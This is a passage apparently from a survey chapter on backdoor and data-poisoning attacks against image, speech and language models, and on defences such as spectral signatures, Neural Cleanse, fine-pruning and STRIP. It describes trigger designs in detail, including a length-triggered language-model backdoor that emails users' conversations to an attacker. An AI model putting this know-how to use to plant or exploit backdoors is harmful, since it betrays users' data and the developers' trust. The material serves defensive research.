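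Since 2023 the question has therefore shifted from how large a share of the training data outsiders could control to whether they could place a few hundred documents in it. But the estimate of up to a million pages relies on the figure of 250, which Souly and colleagues got by testing models straight after pretraining, with a backdoor that only produced gibberish. Hu and colleagues tested a command-running backdoor triggered by a rare string, and it reached only 10.5% in their largest model even with 0.1% of the text poisoned, so a few hundred documents may be far too few for some attacks.

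## Presenting the trigger at test time

The attacker gains nothing from poisoning the training set until the model receives an input containing the trigger. A poisoned model can run for years before that without doing anything unusual. In the linear example above, an absent trigger adds nothing to the score for the target label, however large the trigger's weight, so the model relies on the rest of the input, which it learned to classify from clean data.

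How hard this step is depends on the trigger. To blend a pattern into a whole image, an attacker has to alter the image between the camera and the model. Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, note that most backdoor research assumed this access, which they consider a strong assumption. At an office door, it would make the backdoor nearly pointless, because someone who can alter the camera's images could replace them with a photograph of the privileged employee. An attacker can avoid this problem by wearing glasses as the trigger, and anyone can type a trigger into a public chatbot. Some triggers also appear in ordinary inputs without any action by the attacker.

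### Success at different blend ratios

Chen and colleagues tested each model with blended patterns at two or three strengths. These are their full results, in per cent:

| Pattern | Training ratio | Poisoned samples | Clean accuracy | Success at test ratio 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 97.26 | 37.26 | 83.00 | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 230 | 97.19 | 48.03 | 91.79 | – |
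| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 97.13 | 92.96 | 99.89 | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 1,154 | 95.59 | 94.01 | 99.92 | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 115 | 97.73 | 24.20 | 75.44 | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 230 | 97.62 | 58.67 | 95.70 | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 577 | 97.61 | 83.69 | 99.61 | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 1,154 | 97.22 | 94.19 | 99.99 | – |
| Random | 0.1 | 115 | 97.81 | 3.38 | 38.48 | 68.88 |
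| Random | 0.1 | 230 | 97.59 | 8.69 | 53.77 | 96.74 |
| Random | 0.1 | 577 | 97.49 | 27.96 | 85.92 | 99.87 |
| Random | 0.1 | 1,154 | 96.91 | 44.90 | 95.63 | 100 |
| Random | 0.2 | 115 | 97.82 | 1.83 | 53.74 | 97.43 |
| Random | 0.2 | 230 | 97.90 | 5.06 | 74.70 | 99.92 |
| Random | 0.2 | 577 | 97.73 | 6.80 | 75.02 | 99.97 |
| Random | 0.2 | 1,154 | 97.72 | 14.17 | 93.15 | 100 |

With the random pattern, a training ratio of 0.2 and 115 poisoned samples, the success rate was 1.83%, 53.74% or 97.43%, depending only on the test ratio. Someone who tested this model only at a ratio of 0.1 could call it safe, even though a test at 0.5 would show that it is badly compromised. The trigger also changes the image much more at 0.5. A pixel with the value 100 ends up between 90 and about 115 at a ratio of 0.1, but between 50 and about 177 at 0.5, where the noise is obvious to anyone who sees the image.

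In every row, a stronger test trigger worked better. When Chen and colleagues gave the models the pattern alone (equivalent to a test ratio of 1), the models always answered with the target label. Their confidence threshold of 0.85 probably explains some of the failures at low ratios.

In the linear example, a trigger worked whenever it was as strong in testing as in training. But here, with 115 poisoned samples, the random pattern succeeded on only 3.38% of images when used at a ratio of 0.1 in both training and testing. Perhaps the network fitted some of the poisoned samples by memorising the faces, so the pattern needed to be stronger to work on a new face.

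The same rows allow a rough check of the finding by Flynn and colleagues that a stronger trigger in training can weaken the attack at a fixed test strength. The results are mixed, with a stronger training trigger lowering the success rate in ten comparisons, raising it in nine and leaving it unchanged in one. For the random pattern, doubling the training ratio lowered the rate in all four comparisons at a test ratio of 0.1. At 0.2, it raised the rate with 115 and 230 samples and lowered it with 577 and 1,154. At 0.5, it raised the rate in three comparisons, and in the fourth the rate was 100% at both training ratios. For Hello Kitty, the stronger training trigger did worse with 115 and 577 samples and better with 230 and 1,154, at both test ratios.

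The alternation in the Hello Kitty results could well be chance. Chen and colleagues report one figure per setting with no measure of spread, and the columns within a row aren't independent, because they test the same model. The random pattern's results are more orderly. Training with a stronger trigger hurt when the test trigger was weak and helped when it was strong. That would fit the theory, but two training ratios are too few to locate a peak.

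Clean accuracy agrees better with the theory, which predicts that it rises with training strength. It was higher at the stronger ratio in all eight pairs of rows, although one pair differs by only 0.01 points. The lowest accuracy, 95.59%, came from training with 1,154 poisoned samples that used the Hello Kitty pattern at a ratio of 0.02. That model made about twice as many mistakes as the clean one. The pattern is so faint at this ratio that the network trains on more than a thousand nearly ordinary faces with the wrong label, so the poisoning works partly like label flipping.

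### A faint trigger in training and a strong one at test time

Chen and colleagues suggest using a small blend ratio for the poisoned training samples and a large one for the triggered test inputs, because reviewers may go through the training images, but often nobody looks at the picture that a door camera takes. With 115 poisoned samples containing the Hello Kitty pattern at a ratio of 0.02, the attack succeeded on 83.00% of images at a test ratio of 0.2 and on 37.26% at a test ratio of 0.1.

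A faint trigger can require more poisoned samples. On DeepID, the main network Chen and colleagues used, the medium sunglasses needed 57 samples whether or not they were faint. On the pretrained VGG-Face, however, faint sunglasses needed about five times as many samples as full-strength ones for a similar success rate. Sunglasses at full strength in training had a success rate of 86.30% with 115 samples and 93.13% with 230, while faint ones reached 85.44% with 577 and 95.12% with 1,154.

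The tactic also assumes that the attacker has more freedom at test time than in training. Flynn and colleagues assume the opposite. In their example, the attacker can put anything in the training images but can only put a sticker of limited size on a stop sign. Both situations are plausible. Someone can wear glasses at a door, showing the trigger at full strength, without arousing suspicion. A large sticker on a road sign could attract attention, and a driver's camera may see it only from far away.

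### Real glasses in front of a camera

Chen and colleagues also tried the attack with two real pairs of glasses, black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses. They photographed five friends wearing each pair from five angles, which gave 50 photographs. For each test, they left one person out and put the other four people's 20 photographs with the same glasses into the training set under the target label, along with as many as 180 images made by blending a picture of the glasses into YouTube faces. They then tested the model on the left-out person's five photographs with those glasses.

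With the sunglasses, two of the five people reached a success rate of 100% with 40 poisoned samples (20 real photographs and 20 edited images). The other three stayed below 100% even with 200 samples. The reading glasses were less effective, but with 80 samples, at least 20% of each person's photographs worked. Some of the successful photographs showed the glasses almost entirely from the side.

Edited images alone had not been enough, and even with the real photographs, the results varied by person and network. For one of the five friends, the reading glasses worked every time on VGG-Face after 20 poisoned samples, but 200 samples weren't enough on DeepID. An attacker who doesn't know the model can't be sure the backdoor will work for her face.

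Each percentage in this test comes from five photographs. A trigger that works on 55% of photographs would succeed on all five about one time in twenty, so the 100% results don't show that the attack is reliable.

The camera or the room may also have become part of the trigger, because every photograph from the researchers' camera had the target label and every other image came from YouTube. Photographs of the same people without glasses would have tested this. Chen and colleagues report a wrong-trigger rate of 0% for the physical attack, but they don't describe the images behind it. If these were YouTube faces with other glasses pasted on, the result doesn't rule out the camera's influence.

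The single-photograph attack succeeded 100% of the time with each of the 50 photographs as the trigger, but the test apparently used noisy copies of that same photograph rather than a new photograph of the same person.

### Seven objects and ten volunteers

Wenger and colleagues ran a larger test that included photographs without a trigger from the same phone. They photographed ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with each of seven objects and with none. The collection has 535 clean photographs and 2,670 with a trigger. The researchers took three networks that other people had trained to recognise faces and retrained the last layers, with poisoned images making up a quarter of the training set. They repeated every test with each of the ten people as the target. The table gives the average attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets, in per cent:

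| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 (100) | 10 (100) | 10 (99) |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100 (98) | 96 (90) | 98 (90) |
| Sunglasses | 100 (100) | 94 (99) | 100 (100) |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99 (99) | 95 (92) | 99 (90) |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99 (99) | 95 (93) | 99 (90) |
| White tape | 98 (98) | 81 (94) | 95 (97) |
| Bandana | 98 (100) | 98 (94) | 99 (100) |
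| Clip-on earrings | 69 (92) | 85 (63) | 58 (89) |

Six of the seven objects worked well on all three networks, except for the tape on DenseNet. The triggers had a negligible effect on clean accuracy on VGG16, but several lowered it by six to ten points on the other two networks. Wenger and colleagues call the effect negligible overall, but a customer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice a drop that large. The 10% in the first row is what one would get by counting the target person's own photographs as successes. If the other success rates also include those photographs, the 58% for earrings on ResNet50 is really about 53%.

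The earrings failed mainly because of where people wear them. Wenger and colleagues edited photographs to move three of the objects on and off the face and retrained VGG16 each time. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with the earrings on the face and 69% with them off it, compared with 98% and 72% for the bandana and 99% and 81% for the sunglasses. The networks had already learned that the edges of a portrait are little use for identifying people. The researchers retrained only the last layers, which left most of this earlier learning in place, so a network trained from scratch might learn to respond to earrings more easily.

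Poor image quality offers little protection against physical triggers. When Wenger and colleagues blurred, compressed or added noise to the test photographs, the sunglasses and bandana still activated the backdoor, even where the model had begun to misidentify faces that had no trigger. For some of the smaller objects, attack success fell along with clean accuracy.

The attacker in these experiments could photograph everyone in the dataset. Wenger and colleagues also tried a weaker attacker, who supplies photographs of only ten of the 75 people in a larger dataset and picks a target among the other 65. The sunglasses, tattoos and bandana still succeeded at least 97% of the time, while the dots succeeded 85% of the time and the tape 68%.

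In another experiment, Wenger and colleagues pasted sunglasses or a bandana onto clean photographs for training and then tested with the real objects. The real objects worked about as well as pasted ones, whereas Chen and colleagues had found edited images alone insufficient. The results probably differ partly because Wenger and colleagues poisoned up to 40% of a small training set, while 200 samples were about 0.03% of the images that Chen and colleagues used. Wenger and colleagues also tested on the same ten people who appeared in the training set, which probably contributed. Their results are therefore the better evidence that everyday objects can serve as triggers, but only Chen and colleagues tested whether a new person could use one.

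### Moved, dimmed and mirrored triggers

A real object looks different from one photograph to the next, so Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) measured how much change a fixed trigger tolerates in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with a black and grey square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom right corner. The attack always succeeded when the square was in the same place at test time, but the success rate fell below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels. Making the grey pixels darker also weakened the attack sharply, while making them brighter had little effect. Chen and colleagues' blending experiments also showed that a test trigger stronger than the one in training works, while a weaker one often doesn't.

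Li and colleagues then changed the whole test image instead of only the trigger. These are the attack success rates for one of their two networks, VGG-19, in per cent:

| Trigger | Unchanged image | Mirrored | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner square | 100 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| Blended pattern | 100 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| Clean-label patch in four corners | 95.6 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 3.7 |

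Each shrunken image was placed at a random position and padded with black to its original size. The four-corner patch of Turner and colleagues still worked after mirroring because it is symmetrical, but none of the triggers worked after the larger shrink.

The fragility came largely from the training data. When Li and colleagues randomly mirrored and shrank the poisoned images during training, the square trigger worked every time under all of these changes, and the blended pattern worked at least 98.7% of the time. They also printed some triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The model trained with the varied square gave the target label for every photograph, while the model trained without these variations failed. They don't say how many photographs they took, so this result is only a demonstration.

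A network tends to tolerate the kinds of variation present in its training data, which may explain why the physical triggers of Wenger and colleagues did so well. Their photographs showed each object from different angles and in different light, and their training procedure applied random flips, rotations and shifts to every image.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) concludes that physical triggers can be highly effective but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. It adds that making a trigger harder to see often makes it more fragile. *BadCLIP++* (2026) tested printed stickers on models that match images with text. The simple patch of Gu and colleagues lost most of its effect when the sticker was at an angle or the object was off-centre in the picture. A new trigger based on a QR code worked better in these conditions, though the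 comparison relies on pictures of the results.

Triggers for object detectors must tolerate even more variation, because detectors have to find things anywhere in a scene. *DETOUR* (2026) uses an ordinary mug, which appears in the poisoned images at many positions and sizes and from several sides. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses an interaction between objects as the trigger, rather than the appearance of any one object. The attack succeeded nearly every time on four videos with varied light, angles and distances, and about 5% less often on two videos with more extreme conditions. Six videos are a small sample, but the success at long distances is notable because earlier physical attacks had a limit of about ten metres.

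### How exact the trigger has to be

A backdoor can fail to activate for a different object yet still activate when its own trigger is moved, dimmed or strengthened. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the wrong glasses never activated the backdoor. But when a model had been trained with a Hello Kitty blended in at a ratio of 0.02, the attack still succeeded at 0.2, where the pattern is ten times as strong and the pixel values are quite different. This suggests that the trigger does not have to match the training pattern exactly.

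*TrojanTO* (2025) measured this tolerance for inexact triggers in models that control simulated robots. The trigger set three of the numbers that describe the robot's state to particular values, and the researchers changed each value at random by up to 5%. The attack success rate fell from 98.0% to 89.7% in one task, and in the other two it fell by one point or not at all. The decline was gradual, as expected of a model whose output changes smoothly with its input.

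A backdoor that responds to approximate triggers is useful to an attacker who can't control the lighting. However, inputs that nobody intended as triggers can also activate it, and a defender can look for it by searching for approximate triggers. Training on correctly labeled near misses can narrow the backdoor, as clean photographs of people in other glasses may have done for Chen and colleagues.

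### Triggers that occur without the attacker acting

Some triggers are already present in ordinary inputs. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) searched large image collections such as ImageNet for common objects that appear alongside the labelled ones. Relabelling selected images turns such an object into a physical trigger, and models trained on the relabelled data behaved like models trained on specially photographed data.

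Trigger-like patterns can exist even in models that nobody poisoned. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 of them in 56 normally trained models from the internet. An attacker who discovers one can use it much like a planted backdoor, without touching the training data. This is another reason to compare results with those of a clean model.

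Ordinary words can be the trigger in language models. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested this on three models, using 1,000 queries with the trigger and 5,000 general queries without it for each configuration. The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time in every configuration. A single trigger word also activated the backdoor by accident on about 1% of the general queries, and a combination of two words on 0.2% to 0.3%. Even at the lower rate, a service that handles 100,000 queries a day would have 200 to 300 accidental activations daily. The rate could be higher among users who often discuss the subject that the words come from.

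In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, rather than anything in its words. Language models usually process many tokens in parallel, so they need separate information about the order of the tokens. Their designers therefore encode each token's position, which also gives the model a way to tell long inputs from short ones. Wen and colleagues poisoned the training data with texts above a certain length and gave them all the target label.

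In a task that sorts news articles by topic, 90 poisoned samples gave an average success rate of 91.43%. The clean model already gave the target label to 25% of the inputs that met the length condition, because some of the articles belonged to that topic, so the backdoor accounts for about 66 percentage points of the success rate.

Wen and colleagues confirmed that the trigger was the distance between tokens, as measured by their position numbers, and not the content of long articles. They took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the threshold of 90, and changed only the position numbers. Adding 40 or 80 to every number made no difference, and the model gave the target label to 24.2% of the texts, about as often as the topic occurs. Doubling the gaps between the numbers raised this to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%.

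Unlike a rare trigger, a common one will also appear in clean training data under correct labels, which can weaken the backdoor. When Wen and colleagues added 100 such clean samples, the success rate fell to 78.12% for a trigger based on one exact length, but was still 94.90% for a trigger based on any length above a threshold. A real dataset might contain far more than 100 long texts, though, and would then be a harder test.

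They also simulated ordinary conversations with a user who knows nothing about the backdoor. The conversation grows with each exchange until it passes the threshold. The poisoned model should then write a command that emails the conversation to the attacker. These are the results:

| Length of conversation in tokens | Trials | Command appeared (%) | Command contained the conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
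| Under 500 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 500 to 700 | 46 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| 700 or more | 32 | 78.1 | 75.0 |

The last column uses a slightly lenient measure, because Wen and colleagues checked only the first 30 tokens of the email. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept, since a command does harm only if some other software carries it out. The backdoor also did not switch on exactly at the length threshold. In a related test with a threshold of 64 tokens, it was active 15% of the time at 60 tokens and became fully reliable only at 67.

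A person's voice can be a trigger too. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) altered speech-recognition models to transcribe one speaker's words falsely and everyone else's correctly. The main target was the actor Judi Dench. The researchers used two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of synthetic speech imitating her voice, and tested the models on recordings from other sessions. Whisper-medium gave the false transcript for 90.2% of her clips and 1.7% of other speakers' clips. For Parakeet, the rates were 97.0% and 0%.

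The attack had detectable side effects. On recordings not used in training, Whisper-medium's word error rate rose from 6.69% to 13.24%. None of these recordings came from the target speaker, yet one other model gave the false transcript for about a fifth of them and another for about a quarter. Krčo and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the fine-tuning, as in the outsourcing scenario of Gu and colleagues. They trained the models to tell speakers apart before adding the false transcripts. Contributing false transcripts alone could teach a model a fixed phrase, but the result was less selective.

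### When the need for a trigger limits the attack

Having to present a trigger limits an attacker most when the input passes through a place that someone else controls. To use the glasses at the office door, a person has to stand in front of the camera and risk a guard noticing that the system has misidentified her. A rule that people must take off their glasses would stop this attack even if the backdoor remained in the model. A change to the camera would also stop it if it altered the trigger more than the backdoor tolerates. The attacker usually can't rehearse, and a failed attempt may leave a record.

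These obstacles mostly disappear when a service accepts inputs from anyone. A user of a public chatbot can type a trigger exactly, repeat it and try variations. Wen and colleagues call someone who does this the colluding user, whether that person is the attacker or an accomplice.

With a trigger such as length or voice, the attacker needs no access at test time but can't control when the backdoor activates. That suits an attack where any activation is useful, such as leaking data from whoever happens to have a long conversation. It is useless for an attack that must happen at a chosen time and place, such as opening a particular door on a particular evening. The attacker also needs a way to benefit remotely. For example, a backdoor that leaks conversations by email fails if the model can't send emails or a person has to approve each one.

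A common trigger is also hard to keep out of ordinary tests. An evaluation that includes long conversations would activate the length backdoor, although the tester might mistake the result for an ordinary fault. A rare trigger avoids this but, unlike group-level fairness poisoning, requires someone to deliver it.

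## Finding and removing a backdoor

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, the trained model, or the inputs that reach the model in use. The company with the face-recognition door can check all three. Someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have its training data, and a customer of an online service sees only inputs and outputs.

### Three early defences

Chen and colleagues tried three defences against their own attacks, and none of them was reliable.

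They first considered counting the images under each name, since every poisoned sample carries the same label. But the clean dataset already had far more images of some people than of others, so 57 more images under one name would look normal.

They then tried removing unusual images. They averaged all the training images pixel by pixel, measured how far each image was from this average, and removed the 5% farthest away. This removed none of the poisoned samples in either the single-photograph attack or the faint glasses attack. In a training set of about 600,000 images, it would have discarded around 30,000 clean ones.

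The paper barely explains this failure, but the calculation suggests two reasons. The calculation ignores the labels, although the false label is almost the only thing wrong with the sample in the single-photograph attack. It also gives very little weight to a faint trigger. An image of 47 × 55 pixels has 7,755 colour values. If each value differs from the average by 50, the distance is √(7,755 × 50²), or about 4,403. If faint glasses raise a tenth of the values by 30, and half of those values started above the average and half below, the distance grows to about 4,482, an increase of less than 2%. A dark room or a bright background would change the distance far more.

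The third defence was to retrain only the last layer of VGG-Face, the network pretrained on clean faces, and leave its first 37 layers as they were. The table compares the samples that the researchers used with this network and with DeepID:

| Trigger | Blend ratio in training and testing | DeepID: samples and success rate | VGG-Face: samples and success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single photograph | – | 5, 100% | 5, 100% |
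| Random pattern | 0.2 and 0.5 | 115, 97.43% | 11, 99.86% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 and 0.2 | 230, 95.70% | 1,154, 92.70% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium | 1 and 1 | 57, about 90% | 230, 93.13% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium | 0.2 and 1 | 57, above 90% | 1,154, 95.12% |

The clean layers made some attacks harder, but the random pattern needed only 11 samples. The DeepID results for this pattern start at 115 samples, so DeepID might also have learned it from fewer. Photographs of real glasses worked about as well on VGG-Face as on DeepID.

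This defence fails because the last layer still learns from the poisoned samples. The fixed layers turn each image into a list of features, and the last layer gives every feature a weight for every name. If the trigger changes the features in a consistent way, the last layer can learn to link that change to the target label. The random pattern may change the features in a very distinctive way because it doesn't resemble anything in an ordinary photograph, while a faint cartoon may barely change them. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

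### Searching the training data

Later defences compare images by their representations instead of their pixels. An image's representation is the list of numbers that the last hidden layer produces for it. A backdoored network gives the same label to the privileged employee and to strangers in glasses, but based on different features. The defences rely on this difference appearing in the representations.

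Tran, Li and Mądry published a method based on this idea, called spectral signatures, in 2018. It has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the representations R(xᵢ) of its images and subtract their mean, R̄.
3. Find v, the direction in which these representations vary most.
4. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄)·v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest. The number to remove is one and a half times the largest number of poisoned samples that the defender expects.

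Suppose a label has 90 clean images and 10 poisoned ones. Along the trigger's direction, the clean images are all at 0 and the poisoned ones at 8. The mean is 0.8, so a clean image scores 0.8² = 0.64 and a poisoned one scores 7.2² = 51.84. The variance along this direction is 0.1 × 0.9 × 8² = 5.76. If the clean images vary most with lighting, with a variance of 4, the method picks the trigger's direction because 5.76 is larger, and it finds the poisoned images.

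With 1 poisoned image in 100, the variance along the trigger's direction is only 0.01 × 0.99 × 8², or about 0.63, so the method picks the lighting instead of the trigger and removes the wrong images. In Chen and colleagues' dataset, 57 poisoned samples would make up about 11% of the images labeled with an average name, but the 5 samples of the single-photograph attack would make up about 1%.

In tests on CIFAR-10, Tran's group used 250 poisoned images, about 5% of a class, to plant a backdoor with a success rate above 90%. After they removed the highest-scoring images and retrained the model, its error on triggered images was within one percentage point of a clean network's.

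Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and others also published in 2018, uses the same representations. It reduces each one to a few numbers, then sorts the images under each label into two groups by similarity. If one group is much smaller than the other, that suggests poisoning. The defender can also train a network without the suspect group and use it to label those images. If it classifies most of them as other people, their original labels were probably false. The method found poisoned handwritten digits with an accuracy above 99%, while grouping the raw pixels worked much worse.

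A procedure that always sorts a label's examples into two groups will also split clean labels. The YouTube collection has about two videos per person, so the two groups for a clean label could simply be the two videos. The label would look especially suspicious if the person wore glasses in only one of them.

Both methods assume that poisoned and clean images can be separated in the model's representation. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues review this assumption and several others. They find that such methods work against a broad range of attacks, but that attackers who know which detector a defender uses can often avoid it. Mądry, a co-author, had helped devise spectral signatures.

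Another approach assumes that poisoned samples don't help the model classify clean images, so a defender can look for groups of samples that contribute nothing to accuracy on the rest of the data. These could include a stranger's photograph under the wrong name. But a correctly labelled bird with a faint patch still teaches the model something about birds, so this approach can miss the clean-label attacks of Turner and colleagues, as Khaddaj and colleagues point out.

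A defender can also limit the influence of poisoned samples without finding them. In 2021, Levine and Feizi split the training set into separate parts, trained a model on each, and had the models vote on the label. A poisoned sample lies in only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 57 models switch from the correct label to the target label, the correct label's lead shrinks by 114 votes. A lead of at least 115 is therefore safe against any 57 poisoned samples, whatever the trigger.

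For the face-recognition data, this guarantee would require at least 115 models, even if they all agreed. Each would train on about 5,200 of the 600,000 images, or about four per person. Khaddaj and colleagues object more generally that many features a model needs occur in only a few training examples, so if the model is to stay accurate, the method can guarantee safety only against a limited number of poisoned samples.

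### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

A defender who doesn't have the training data can still search for an input pattern that behaves like a trigger. Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) does this for each label in turn. It needs the model and some clean images.

For a label t, the method looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. Together they change an image x to

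x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

This is the blending formula with a separate blend ratio for every pixel. The method adjusts m and Δ to minimise the average over the clean images of

L(f_θ(x′), t) + λ Σ m

The first term is small when the model gives label t to the altered images, and the second is small when the mask changes little of the image. The result is roughly the smallest change that makes the model give label t to every image.

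In a clean model, turning every image into a particular class should take a fairly large change, of similar size for every class. A backdoor provides a shortcut to its target label, so the mask for that label should be unusually small. To decide what counts as unusual, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. The outlier score is

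(median − mask size) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the scale match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. Suppose the mask sizes for ten labels are 12, 52, 58, 61, 64, 66, 68, 71, 75 and 80. The median is 65. The distances from it, in increasing order, are 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 53, so the MAD is 6.5. The label with the mask of 12 scores

(65 − 12) / (1.4826 × 6.5) = 53 / 9.64 = 5.5

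The usual threshold is 2, so the defender should suspect this label. The label with the next smallest mask, 52, scores 1.3. Wang's group reported scores above 3 for all their poisoned models and below 2 for all their clean ones.

The method assumes the trigger is small. If the mask of 12 had been 60, its score would have been 0.6 and the model would have passed. A pattern blended over a whole face image at a ratio of 0.2 has a mask size of 0.2 × 2,585 pixels, or 517, compared with 100 for an opaque patch of 10 × 10 pixels. The search might find a smaller substitute for the pattern, but it isn't guaranteed to.

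The method is also harder to use on models with many labels. If the mask sizes of a clean model followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of labels would score above 2 by chance. That averages to fewer than one label in a ten-label model, but about 29 in the face-recognition experiments, where each of 1,283 people is a label. The defender would need a stricter threshold for that many labels, and would have to run the search 1,283 times.

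### Removing a backdoor by pruning

Once a scanner has found a likely trigger, a defender can put it on clean images, give them their true labels and train the model on them. Fine-pruning doesn't require the trigger. Kang Liu published it in 2018 with Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, who had also written *BadNets*. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run clean images through the network and record how active each neuron in one of the later layers is on average.
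2. Remove the least active neurons one by one until accuracy on the clean images starts to fall.
3. Train the remaining network for a while on clean data.

The reasoning is that neurons that are barely active on clean images may be the ones that detect the trigger, which fits the spare capacity described earlier. In the best cases, fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate to 0% while clean accuracy fell by 0.4%. The tests included a face-recognition network with the sunglasses backdoor of Chen and colleagues.

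If the same neurons handle both the trigger and ordinary features, pruning them damages the model before it removes the backdoor. The final training on clean data can still help, since it sometimes weakens backdoors. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, and so can't tell whether the backdoor is gone.

### Checking inputs as they arrive

A defender who can only send inputs to the model and read its probabilities can use STRIP, which Gao, the lead author of the 2020 review of backdoor attacks, published with others in 2019. It tests each incoming image before the system accepts the model's answer:

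1. Make many copies of the image and mix each one with a different clean image.
2. Run the mixtures through the model and calculate the entropy of each prediction, −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of label j.
3. Average the entropies and reject the image if the average is below a threshold.

Mixing two ordinary faces should produce an uncertain prediction. If the model gives four names a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is 2 bits. If one image contains a trigger strong enough to survive the mixing, the model still predicts the target label. With a probability of 0.97 for that label and 0.01 for each of three others, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Gao's group set the threshold so that STRIP wrongly rejected 1% of clean images, and it then accepted fewer than 1% of triggered ones.

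The method assumes that the trigger works whatever else is in the picture. A class-specific trigger breaks this assumption because it depends on the image's class, which the mixing also disturbs. Mixing may also make a weak trigger too faint to work. If the defender mixes the images in equal parts, a Hello Kitty pattern at a ratio of 0.2 drops to 0.1. At that strength, Chen and colleagues' attack with 115 faint samples mostly failed even without a second face in the picture.

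STRIP can stop an attack at the door without anyone having found the backdoor, but it gives no warning until someone presents the trigger.

### Triggers and natural features

All these methods look for something unusual, but clean data and clean models contain unusual things too. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without making assumptions about the data or the attack, a defender cannot distinguish a trigger from a natural feature.

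They support this with two examples from ImageNet. In one, they used software to add hats to pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they put a hat on something else. Every poisoned image was correctly labelled and could occur in a clean dataset. In the other example, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a picture of a fish made the model answer "tennis ball". Like the natural triggers that Tao and colleagues found in normally trained models, this one involves no poisoned samples that a defender could find.

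A detector cannot distinguish images poisoned with a hat trigger from clean images of cats in hats without more information about how the data was produced. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on some assumption, stated or not. They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

To define strength, they consider many training sets drawn at random from the same data. For a feature φ, let g(k) be the model's average output for the correct label on examples with that feature, when exactly k training examples have it. The strength is the effect of one more example:

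s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Khaddaj and colleagues developed an algorithm that flags the training examples sharing the strongest feature and removes them. A feature is strong, such as a rare dog breed, if one more training example with it helps the model a lot on other examples that have it. Sky is a weak feature because one more picture with sky in it changes very little. To measure the strength of a trigger, they put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, labelled them all as one class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The output on poisoned images rose steadily with the number of poisoned images in training, while the output on clean images didn't change.

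They justify the assumption by arguing that a weaker trigger wouldn't matter much. If some natural feature had a stronger effect, an attacker would do better to use that feature, and a defender would have no reason to remove the trigger first. This is reasonable for an attack that works nearly every time. It seems less safe for face recognition, where each person's face is a rare feature with a strong effect on the model, much like the dog breed. The algorithm might flag an employee who has few photographs.

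The impossibility argument applies only to a defender who knows nothing beyond the suspect data. Defenders often know more. A company can photograph its privileged employee again and compare the new pictures with those labeled with her name. A small set of clean images can also help find false labels, as in the test by Turner and colleagues. Neither check would expose the cats in hats, because their labels are correct.

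A defender may also not need to know whether a weakness is deliberate. If a tennis ball or a pair of glasses can control the model's answer, the developer should probably fix the model either way. The distinction matters more to someone deciding whether to dismiss an insider or stop buying from a supplier.

### The results of TrojAI

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, ran a programme called TrojAI from 2020 to develop scanners for trained models. Teams submitted scanners, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results.

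The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it on any input. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other clean and poisoned models for comparison. Trigger inversion reconstructs a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. It takes much more computing time, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models.

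The main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a scanner rates a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect scanner 1.

Object detectors were difficult to scan because a picture contains many boxes that a trigger could affect. Older scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours per model, but the round allowed ten minutes. A team led from Purdue University built a scanner called ODSCAN that took a few hundred seconds. It first tries to change all the boxes at once, then concentrates on those that respond most. It also restricts the reconstructed trigger to polygons, since a real trigger for an object detector is usually a patch. Its ROC-AUC was 0.951 in one round and 0.926 in a harder one.

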